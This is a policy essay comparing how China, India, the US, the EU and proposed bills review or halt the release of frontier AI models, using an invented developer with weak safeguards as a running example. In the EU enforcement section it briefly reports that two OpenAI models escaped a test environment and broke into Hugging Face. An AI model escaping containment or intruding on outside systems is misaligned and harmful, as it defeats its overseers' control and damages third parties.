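Since November 2025, companies have had a detailed national standard to test against, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It is formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it is meant to support filing and registration. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which all sell AI models, helped draft it.

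The standard lists 31 risks. The first 17 cover content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and discrimination, with eight named kinds and a catch-all category. The rest cover commercial violations such as intellectual property infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions on these risks, draws 1,000 or more at random, and passes if at least 90% of the model's answers contain none of the 31 risks. It also uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

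These pass marks apply to averages. The bank of questions the model should refuse needs only 500 entries, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks it covers. A model that answered all 20 questions on one risk and refused the other 480 would pass with 96%. The standard has no separate category for help with biological weapons or hacking, or for loss of control, although questions about weapons could come under national security, terrorism or content that other laws prohibit. Carvao (2026) observed in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that China's system is closely tied to information control, whereas the US government presents its own testing as a matter of national security, cybersecurity and safety.

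Officials may test whatever they like, since they have not published what they look for. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to come first.

New versions of a model mostly don't go through the procedure. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and found that the registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are different models, share one entry. The latest official notice fits this pattern, listing 133 new filings in two months and one change to an existing filing. The standard does call for companies to reassess their models after important updates, but they do this themselves. China therefore checks a company's first public chatbot with some care but may never examine the much more capable model that replaces it.

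### The invented case in Guangzhou

Suppose the developer is a Guangzhou company launching its first public chatbot. It finishes its tests on 1 March, and we generously assume that its whole file is ready the same day. It submits its safety assessment, blocked-keyword list, data-labelling rules and test questions, along with two sets of test accounts. One set has the company's extra filters switched on and the other has them off, so the reviewers can see how the model behaves without them.

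The three failures are acceptable under the national standard. If the model keeps failing at that rate, it will answer about 9 of 300 questions it should refuse, and the standard allows 15. The standard compares the observed rate with the pass mark and does not require the company to allow for chance. A developer that could not prove a failure rate below 5% to a strict agency would therefore pass here, even though Chinese applicants also have to supply the evidence. A provincial reviewer who tries the biology questions may still dislike three detailed answers about weapons and ask the company to retrain the model. The reviewer does not have to prove that the answers are dangerous, and in practice the company can only comply and resubmit.

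The company cannot launch on 15 March. Qian estimates that the review of a new model usually takes two to five months, so the filing number would arrive between early May and early August, or later if the company has to resubmit. The company cannot treat a lack of reply as approval, because the Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for either regulator and provides no way to launch without a number.

If the company launches anyway, the regulator can order it to suspend the service, and private companies may act before the regulator does. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), quotes the store's explanation that the apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China. A chatbot that isn't in an app store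 loses many of its users, so the store's check acts as an extra penalty.

The company can still start earning money on 15 March by using the model internally or offering it abroad, since the registry covers neither. Bit Wise expected some companies to launch overseas first while they waited. Sales to business customers are less strictly regulated, although officials sometimes apply the filing requirement to those products too.

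### India's fortnight of "explicit permission"

India came close to a rule like this in March 2024, but dropped it after two weeks. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to internet platforms. Under the advisory, anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users had to do so "with explicit permission of the Government of India", as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. Platforms also had to label the output as possibly unreliable.

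The ministry had already sent an advisory about deepfakes in December, but the immediate trigger for the new one was more political. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), it followed an answer that Google's Gemini had given a journalist about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and it came as the government was increasing its scrutiny of foreign technology companies before national elections.

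As written, the sentence about permission states a general ban and an exception by government decision, which are the core of a licence. The advisory had hardly any of the other parts of a licence. It did not define an unreliable model, name an official who would decide, describe an application or set a standard. Its legal force was also doubtful, since advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains. The ministry presented it as guidance on duties that platforms already had under India's information technology rules.

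The invented developer would have had trouble working out whether the advisory covered it. Its safeguards hold 97 times in 100, which it considers good enough, so it might decide that its model is neither under test nor unreliable and launch on 15 March without asking. If it did ask and heard nothing, it would have to wait indefinitely under the advisory's wording. It would not know what it had to prove or on what grounds the ministry might refuse. If it launched without permission, the ministry could punish it only for breaking the underlying rules, not for ignoring the advisory itself. A large foreign platform that had just annoyed the government might still have waited, to be safe.

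Startup founders objected quickly. IPRMENTLAW (2024) records that Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* (2024) reports that the new version removed the need for permission and a duty to send the ministry a status report. The law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) attributes the revision to ambiguities in the first text.

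Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the reversal as a sign of agility, but it is at least as much a sign of how little work had gone into the first version. A ministry can announce a ban in one sentence, but it needs staff, tests and criteria before it can grant permission to anyone. Until it has them, the ban is either total or unenforced. The Indian government never built anything that could have issued a licence, so the episode does not show that the country considered and rejected licensing.

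### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme within 90 days to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, which sounds like an approval requirement.

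Section 4(b) of the bill prohibits anyone from deploying such a system unless they comply with section 4(a), which requires developers to take part in the programme and give the Secretary of Energy whatever information is needed for it. The Secretary may request the source code, the training data and the model's weights. Deployment means giving anyone outside the developer access, including by publishing an open-source model. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. That minimum is a thousand times what New York will charge for a missing disclosure statement.

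But the bill does not require anyone to approve the result. Under section 5(b) the programme offers classified testing, attacks the models with methods at least as strong as those of real adversaries, and gives each participant a formal report on the risks it has identified. It also develops "recommended" containment protocols. The bill sets no pass mark and gives no one the power to refuse a model or attach conditions to its release. It does not require the tests to be complete before deployment. Biometric Update's description is therefore too strong, unless the department makes early testing a condition of taking part.

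The invented developer could launch on 15 March under this bill. It would join the programme, give the department its weights and answer its requests. If the government's testers then found that the safeguards failed 10 times in 100, the department would write that in the report, and the developer could still launch. The developer would not have to prove that its model was safe. The department would have no grounds to object, and officials who wanted to stop the launch would need some other law. A developer that withheld its weights would break the law even if its model were harmless.

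The department would have one indirect way to delay a release. Developers must provide information "necessary" for the programme, and the Secretary decides what to ask for. Each unanswered request would arguably put the developer in breach and trigger the deployment ban, so a hostile official could prolong the delay by sending a new request every week. A court might eventually call this a licence under the Administrative Procedure Act, since the official would in effect decide when the developer could release. Nothing in the bill suggests that its sponsors intended this.

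The two senators behind the 2025 bill seem to have had licensing in mind for later. Carpenter and Ezell count their 2023 framework among the proposals for licensing AI. The 2025 bill gives the department 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which must recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The department must also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation, if such a system seems likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *Review* (2025), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, acknowledged that the bill gives the department no regulatory power, but considered it a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into an active one.

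Congress has not taken up Hawley's bill. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

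## Review with a deadline: when silence counts as consent

In Guangzhou, a company waits for a filing number that officials have no deadline to issue. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company could launch its model before the government had finished testing it. Many older laws fall between these two approaches. They require a company to notify an agency and wait a fixed period while officials review the filing, after which the company may go ahead unless the agency has acted. Congress chose this arrangement for new medicines in 1938 and for new chemicals in 1976, and US law still uses it for large mergers and clinical trials.

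The default matters because agencies are often late. Suppose the official assigned to read the invented developer's report is busy with another model until May. If silence counts as consent after 30 days, the public bears the risk of a model that nobody at the agency has reviewed. If it counts as refusal, the developer loses two months of sales, and perhaps its lead over a rival, even if the model is harmless.

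### Mergers: thirty days, then a court

The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the US antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. Before the Act, companies often completed suspect mergers before either agency had reviewed them, and judges were reluctant to break up the combined business afterwards. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes a natural-gas merger that the government fought for 17 years, in litigation that reached the Supreme Court seven times. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo, because no court can recall the copies.

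Under the Act, the companies must wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a cash offer directly to shareholders. If neither agency acts, they may close the deal. An agency that wants more time must send them a "second request" for documents before the period ends. It then has up to 30 days after they answer, and only a federal court can extend the period again. A company that finds the request excessive can petition a senior official who has no direct responsibility for the case. These limits would prevent an official from holding up a deal by sending a new question every week, which the Secretary of Energy arguably could do to a model release under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

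When the time is up, the agency must either let the deal close or go to court and show that the merger would probably harm competition. In suits filed in fiscal 2025, the FTC later won an injunction against the purchase of a heart-valve company but lost its case against a merger of medical-coatings makers.

Most reported mergers never receive a second request. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported transactions. The agencies could have sent second requests in 1,944 of them and did so in 41, or 2.1%. They questioned a larger share of the biggest deals, 4 of the 19 worth more than $10 billion. They took enforcement action against 18 mergers, including 16 that companies had reported under the Act. Five of the 18 led to contested lawsuits. In the other cases the companies settled, restructured the deal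 or gave it up, so an agency that has to sue to block a deal can still get much of what it wants by being ready to sue.

The waiting period delays harmless deals, though the agencies can end it early. In fiscal 2019 they did so for 1,107 of the 1,507 transactions where companies asked. They suspended early endings in 2021, granted no requests in fiscal 2023, and granted 265 of 911 in 2025. Companies that close without waiting face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

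If the agency stays silent until the waiting period ends, the companies may close the merger, but the agency has not judged whether it is legal. The Act provides that an agency's failure to act does not bar a later challenge under any other law. A frontier AI law could treat silence the same way, so that a developer that launched on 31 March could still face a lawsuit or a stop order in June.

### Clinical trials and medical devices

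The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company test an unapproved drug on people under an "investigational new drug" application. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order not to start. The agency can also let the trial begin sooner. The FDA tells the company in writing when it received the application. This notice only acknowledges receipt, but it sets the date after which the company may start if the FDA has not objected.

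The FDA can put the trial on hold without going to a judge, for example because volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or because the application does not contain enough information to assess the risk. It can therefore stop a trial because it lacks information, whereas an antitrust agency that knows too little about a merger at the deadline will struggle to block it.

Some companies wanted the FDA to delay most holds on trials until the companies had exhausted their appeals. In *New Drug, Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency explained that it had designed the procedure for reviewers who have little time to decide, since a trial may begin 30 days after the company gives notice. Waiting for appeals would have left reviewers with no effective power to stop a trial from starting.

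The same rules reverse the default in one especially sensitive case, emergency trials that enrol patients who are unable to consent. Under the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirement for an IND*, the company needs the FDA's prior written authorisation for these trials. The FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days, but if it doesn't, the trial still may not start. A frontier AI law could divide models in a similar way, treating silence as consent for most of them and requiring a written decision above some level of danger.

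Despite its name, the "premarket notification" that manufacturers must submit before selling many kinds of medical device is a request for permission. It is usually called a 510(k), after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires it. That section tells manufacturers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing a device. Even if the 90 days pass without a decision, they may not sell the device until the FDA issues an order finding it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

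The FDA calls this "clearance" and reserves "approval" for the more demanding process that applies to the riskiest devices. It forbids manufacturers from presenting a cleared device as officially approved. Clearance is still an approval in the sense used here, because selling the device without it is unlawful.

| | Merger notification | Clinical trial application | Device "notification" (510(k)) |
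|---|---|---|---|
| If the agency stays silent | The deal may close after 30 days | The trial may start after 30 days | The manufacturer may not sell |
| How the agency gets more time | Second request, then up to 30 days after the answer | Clinical hold | It withholds the order |
| How the agency stops the company | It asks a court for an injunction | It imposes a hold itself | It finds the device not equivalent, or does nothing |
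| Effect of thin evidence | Favours the company | Can justify a hold | Favours the agency |

If the rules for AI models copied the merger rules, the invented developer would file on 1 March and could launch once the 30 days ended on 31 March. If an official asked for more tests on 20 March and the developer answered on 20 April, the agency would have until 20 May to persuade a judge. If the rules instead copied the trial rules, the official could impose a hold on 25 March because 100 attempts were too few to assess the risk.

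Under the device rules, the developer would wait for an order and would need to show that its model was as safe as a comparable one already on sale. If the older model's safeguards also failed about 3 times in 100, the new model's failures might not count against it, however bad that rate was in absolute terms.

### Wollmann's natural experiment

Lawmakers considering a waiting period need to know whether notice changes what companies do, and merger law offers unusually good evidence. In December 2000 Congress raised the size at which companies had to report a deal from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million, effective in 2001. The agencies could still challenge a deal of any size under the same legal standard, but they would no longer get advance notice of the smaller ones.

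The economist Thomas Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied the result by comparing deals that the change had exempted with larger deals that companies still had to report. Within each set, he separated mergers between competitors, identified by a shared industry code, from other mergers. A booming economy should increase the number of mergers in all four groups. If companies were responding to the loss of scrutiny, only the newly exempt mergers between competitors should rise relative to the other groups, because those are the ones an antitrust agency might stop.

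Wollmann's data covered more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. Among newly exempt deals, the number of mergers between competitors moved with the number of other mergers until 2001, then the two diverged sharply. They did not diverge among deals that companies still had to report. Total notifications fell by 70%, according to Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell by about 90%. His *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) uses an estimate of 324 additional mergers between competitors each year. The results barely changed when he left out software companies, or deals worth more than $150 million, which might have been a poor comparison for small ones. The extra mergers involved more than $50 billion of output over ten years, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened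 antitrust laws* (2019).

Companies also became more secretive. The share of deals with an undisclosed price grew after 2001, and where Wollmann could infer the price from annual accounts, it was usually between about $10 million and $100 million. Most of these deals would have required a report under the original rules. Lawyers were already advising clients that a public announcement could alert the agencies to a deal the agencies would otherwise miss.

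Stapp accepts that the threshold affected how many mergers took place but disputes the conclusion that the extra ones did harm. The industry codes are far broader than the markets antitrust agencies examine, so two "competitors" may never have competed. Companies may have merged more because they avoided the expense of reporting or the risk that an agency would wrongly object. Blocked mergers were too rare to compare, at 13 a year before the change and 9 after it. Wollmann himself wrote that the findings did not settle which threshold was best.

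His later work on kidney dialysis deals with some of this, since dialysis patients use nearby clinics, so local markets are easy to identify. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examines about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of which the buyers had to report. When a reported purchase would have created a highly concentrated local market, the FTC forced a sale in close to 90% of cases. For exempt purchases the figure was near zero, even when the buyer gained a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86%.

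He estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in agency costs, not counting what companies would have spent on compliance. For hospital mergers, however, economists have found no difference in average price effects between reported and unreported deals.

These studies make a strong case that officials cannot enforce a law against conduct they don't know about, and that companies notice when officials aren't monitoring them. They do not isolate the effect of notice, because companies that had to report a merger also had to wait before completing it. Antitrust law also already forbids harmful mergers, and two agencies can sue to prevent them. A developer that reports a bad test result in California has much less to fear, because no statute there makes releasing the model illegal on the basis of that result.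 The deterrence that Wollmann measured would probably carry over to AI only if the officials who read the reports had a law to enforce.

### OpenAI's blueprint: compulsory review without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a federal law with a deadline of this kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests some models before release by agreement with developers, would conduct the reviews. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. Companies could not opt out, as they can with the 30-day window in that month's executive order.

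Under the blueprint, CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not "approve or block" it. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline for the review, but the blueprint does not specify how long it would be. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could deploy "without penalty".

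Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and the invented developer hands over its model on 1 March. CAISI finishes on 20 March, finds that the safeguards fail 10 times in 100 rather than 3, and recommends stronger filters. The developer may reject the advice and launch the same day, provided it publishes the finding and its reasons. If CAISI has not finished by 31 March, the developer may launch with no finding to publish. A company with weak safeguards would therefore be better off with a slow evaluator, although the evaluator could not block the launch in either case.

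The blueprint would also give developers an incentive to wait for a safety evaluation, because it would forbid federal agencies to use frontier systems that have not had a recognised one. A developer that launched once the review deadline expired might lose government customers until CAISI or another recognised evaluator assessed its system.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology with the same title as OpenAI's document, Khan (2026) argues that "mandatory" in this design comes close to "advisory". She compares CAISI's role to that of a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. She thinks disclosure backed by liability for severe harm could work for most risks, but she calls it the weakest point of the plan for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

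The argument for OpenAI's version is that officials could not keep a model off the market by delaying, whether for political reasons or out of excess caution. OpenAI also wants developers to keep releasing models in small steps, and it wants several groups of experts, rather than a single gatekeeper, to examine them. Khan grants that keeping a government censor from standing between a company and its release is a legitimate aim, but she objects that the plan does this by removing the only hard stop. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed the opposite, a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

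Khan also worries that Congress could override SB 53 before its replacement works. The blueprint would have Congress override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. Congress can do this with one vote, but CAISI needs years to hire people and develop tests, and there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control.

### Three reviews a month, five models

A deadline matters most when the agency cannot keep up. Suppose it receives 5 models a month and can review 3. If silence counts as consent after a month, 2 models a month are released unreviewed, or 12 after six months. If release requires approval, no model is released unreviewed, but 12 are waiting after six months. A developer that submits a model then will wait about four months before the agency starts reviewing it. After a year, 24 models are waiting and the wait is eight months.

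The agency has completed 18 reviews in six months under either rule. The default determines whether the remaining models are released unexamined or delayed, and who is harmed as a result.

Khan observes that under OpenAI's plan the rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests either funding that matches the workload or a limited extension in place of automatic permission. An extension helps with a temporary surge but not much with a permanent shortage. If the agency may hold each model for one extra month and reviews the oldest first, one model goes out unreviewed in the third month and two in each month after that. After six months, 7 models have gone out unreviewed, compared with 12 without the extension, and another 5 are waiting for review.

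Silence as consent at least lets the agency choose which models to examine. The antitrust agencies depend on this, since they investigate only a small fraction of filings in depth. This approach works because most mergers are harmless and the filings contain enough information to identify the harmful ones. An expanded filing form took effect in February 2025, partly to help staff screen deals within the first 30 days. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and the FTC has appealed. An AI agency that received only a developer's summary could easily spend its three reviews on the wrong models.

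Merger review has already faced such a shortage. Companies reported 3,520 transactions in fiscal 2021, more than twice as many as the year before. In August 2021 the FTC announced that it would send letters to companies whose deals it could not fully investigate in time, warning that companies that closed their deals anyway would do so "at their own risk". It also warned that the absence of a letter did not mean that a deal was lawful (quoted in Paul, Weiss, 2021). The waiting period still ended on the thirtieth day, but its end gave companies less certainty.

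Wilson (2021), an FTC commissioner, objected in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*. She saw the Act as a compromise in which companies accept delay and expense in return for "repose", a reasonable confidence that the government has finished with them, and she thought open-ended investigations would break that bargain. She also doubted that the surge in filings explained the problem, because filings had averaged 359 a month in the late 1990s, compared with 273 over the previous twelve months, and the Justice Department seemed to be coping. If the FTC lacked the staff, she wrote, it should ask Congress for more money.

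The same remedy would cost an AI agency more per reviewer. Khan reads a House draft bill as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects the main constraint to be paying experts whom AI companies also want to hire, with computing power a smaller expense. She counts only about five frontier developers, so the workload may be manageable at first, but it will grow if the agency has to examine every new version and every model that companies use internally.

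## The power to stop a release

An agency with a 30-day deadline and too few reviewers will let developers release some models unexamined. If it can issue stop orders, it can still act against those models later. Under a law that provides only for stop orders, unlike a licensing law, release is lawful until an official or a judge intervenes. The government also usually has the burden of proof, so weak evidence, such as the invented developer's 3 failures in 100 attempts, tends to favour the developer.

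### When a power to stop works like approval

A developer that fears a stop order may ask officials whether they would object before it launches, even though no law requires it. Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $1 million and officials need 14 days to answer informally, so asking costs $14 million. If a shutdown after launch would cost $200 million in refunds and lost customers, and an informal answer removes that risk, asking saves the developer money on average whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 7%.

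The chance that officials will stop a release depends heavily on how the law works. It is high when they receive the test results well before launch, can act without a judge and can object on broad grounds. Developers would then wait for the agency to signal that it has no objection, so the power to stop a release would work much like an approval requirement, but without the standards and procedures that a licensing law normally provides. The chance is close to zero when the results arrive on launch day and officials must convince a court that disaster is imminent.

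According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, a proposed California ballot initiative would have a state commission review companies' notices of planned "AI capability expansions", and the commission could delay the expansions in limited circumstances. Formally, companies would only be giving notice, but if the commission delayed expansions often, they would have to treat the absence of a delay as permission.

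### The EU's rules, step by step

The European Union's AI Act (2024) already combines a reporting duty with a power to stop a release. It puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. By default, this includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold one-tenth of that in the US state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The notification may reach the Commission months before launch, but it covers the model's size rather than its safety, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

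The safety information comes later. The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

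Signatories write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each model they also write a report on the risks, the test results, the safeguards and their reasons for going ahead. They must give the Office access to this report, normally without redactions, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can launch with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later, so officials may not see the complete results until customers already have the model.

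高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the Commission's powers article by article. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The developer must provide access, which can extend to source code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but the Act does not require the developer to wait for an evaluation before launching.

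Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request stronger safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may first open a "structured dialogue" and accept binding commitments from the developer instead. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip this in urgent cases.

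Although these measures are called requests, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. SB 53, by comparison, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

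### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not use these powers against model developers until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after launch. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Mondaq reports that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office about compliance.

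On 2 December, Mätzler was still drawing lessons from the first requests. The harder tests of the Act, an official evaluation of a leading model or a restriction on one, may be some way off. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks companies should worry most about having to stop using a system until they can prove that it complies. Such an order would shift the burden of proof to the company, much as a licence does.

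The Commission also has to learn of a problem before it can act. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office now has an anonymous channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on someone else's model. Its general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers.

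### The invented case in the EU

Suppose the developer in the invented case has signed the Code. It would have notified the Commission during training, perhaps months before the bad result on 1 March. When it gets that result, it has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own framework's criteria, and strengthen the safeguards if it is not. It does not have to tell the AI Office about the three failures yet.

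The developer launches the model on 15 March and sends in its report the same day. The AI Office doubts that a 3% failure rate is acceptable and asks for more information. Suppose the developer takes two weeks to answer, the Office takes four weeks to run its own tests and the developer gets two weeks to comment on the findings. On about 10 May, eight weeks after the launch, the Commission could then require stronger filters or a restriction.

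The Commission would also need better evidence than the three failures. It would have a good case for a serious and substantiated concern if its own evaluators got 10 dangerous answers in 100 attempts and specialists judged that the answers would help someone make a weapon. It would not have one if the evaluators got 2 and the answers resembled a textbook. The AI Act is therefore a notification law backed by a strong power to stop a release. It could work like approval if developers began using informal talks to clear their results with the Office before launch.

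### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

The US federal government has no such statute, and several groups are competing to write one. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It proposes that a government agency be able to act when it finds one of four violations:

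1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The independent evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the evaluator found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with its safeguards on.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It could act only on evidence from the developer or the evaluator, so an official who disagreed with both about a model's risk could not intervene.

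The framework is less definite about who should issue the order. One option would let the agency act only by suing. In an emergency, a court could fast-track the case, or the agency could impose a provisional measure that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could challenge any remedy through an expedited court procedure.

By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill based on these ideas among lawmakers. Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only to prevent an imminent disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes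 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An evaluator that identified such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

Under the framework, a missing evaluation could be enough for a ban on new releases, but under the draft as Baker Botts describes it, only an imminent disaster could justify blocking a model. A developer that skipped its evaluation would therefore face other penalties under the draft but could still release its model. The draft also leaves out one of the framework's four risk categories, AI systems that automate research in dangerous fields.

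Under the draft bill, no other federal agency could halt a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. That would matter to Anthropic because in June the Commerce Department forced its two most advanced models offline with an export-control letter. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. The dispute now includes whether this draft is strong enough.

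### The invented case under the draft bill

The developer's evaluator learns of the three failures and has to decide whether they amount to an imminent risk. Biological weapons are on the list, so the subject qualifies. If the evaluator decides on 15 March, the day of the launch, that the risk is imminent, its report could reach the Commerce Department as late as 18 March, and the model would stay on sale until a judge ruled.

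Commerce would probably lose. It would have to show that the three answers gave real help, that somebody able to use them was likely to do so soon, and that more than 50 people could be killed or seriously injured. A test of the filters can provide evidence only for the first. Even a failure rate of 10 in 100 would not change much, because it would not show that an attack was near.

The result could be different under the June framework. If the evaluator concluded that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards, that would be a violation, and the agency would not have to show that the harm was imminent.

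### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The numbers match those in Anthropic's draft, but the bill defines imminence loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a disaster that could be far off. The invented developer's model could meet this definition on 14 March, the day before its launch, if the three failures showed a foreseeable and material risk. A court might well read the definition more strictly.

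The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless the Secretary found that the risk was too imminent. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last for up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The department would have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported its order, but the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would preside.

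A final order would require a written finding and lapse after 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Only once the order was final could the developer challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this deferential test, the judge would consider whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable, not whether the judge would have made the same one.

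If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. At $1 million a day, the developer could lose $45 million without a judge reviewing the evidence. The bill does stop the Secretary from doing this again on the same facts.

An order could also allow a model only with specified safeguards. A developer could apply to the Secretary to lift the restriction, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. This would resemble a conditional licence, except that the department would have to justify every renewal. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

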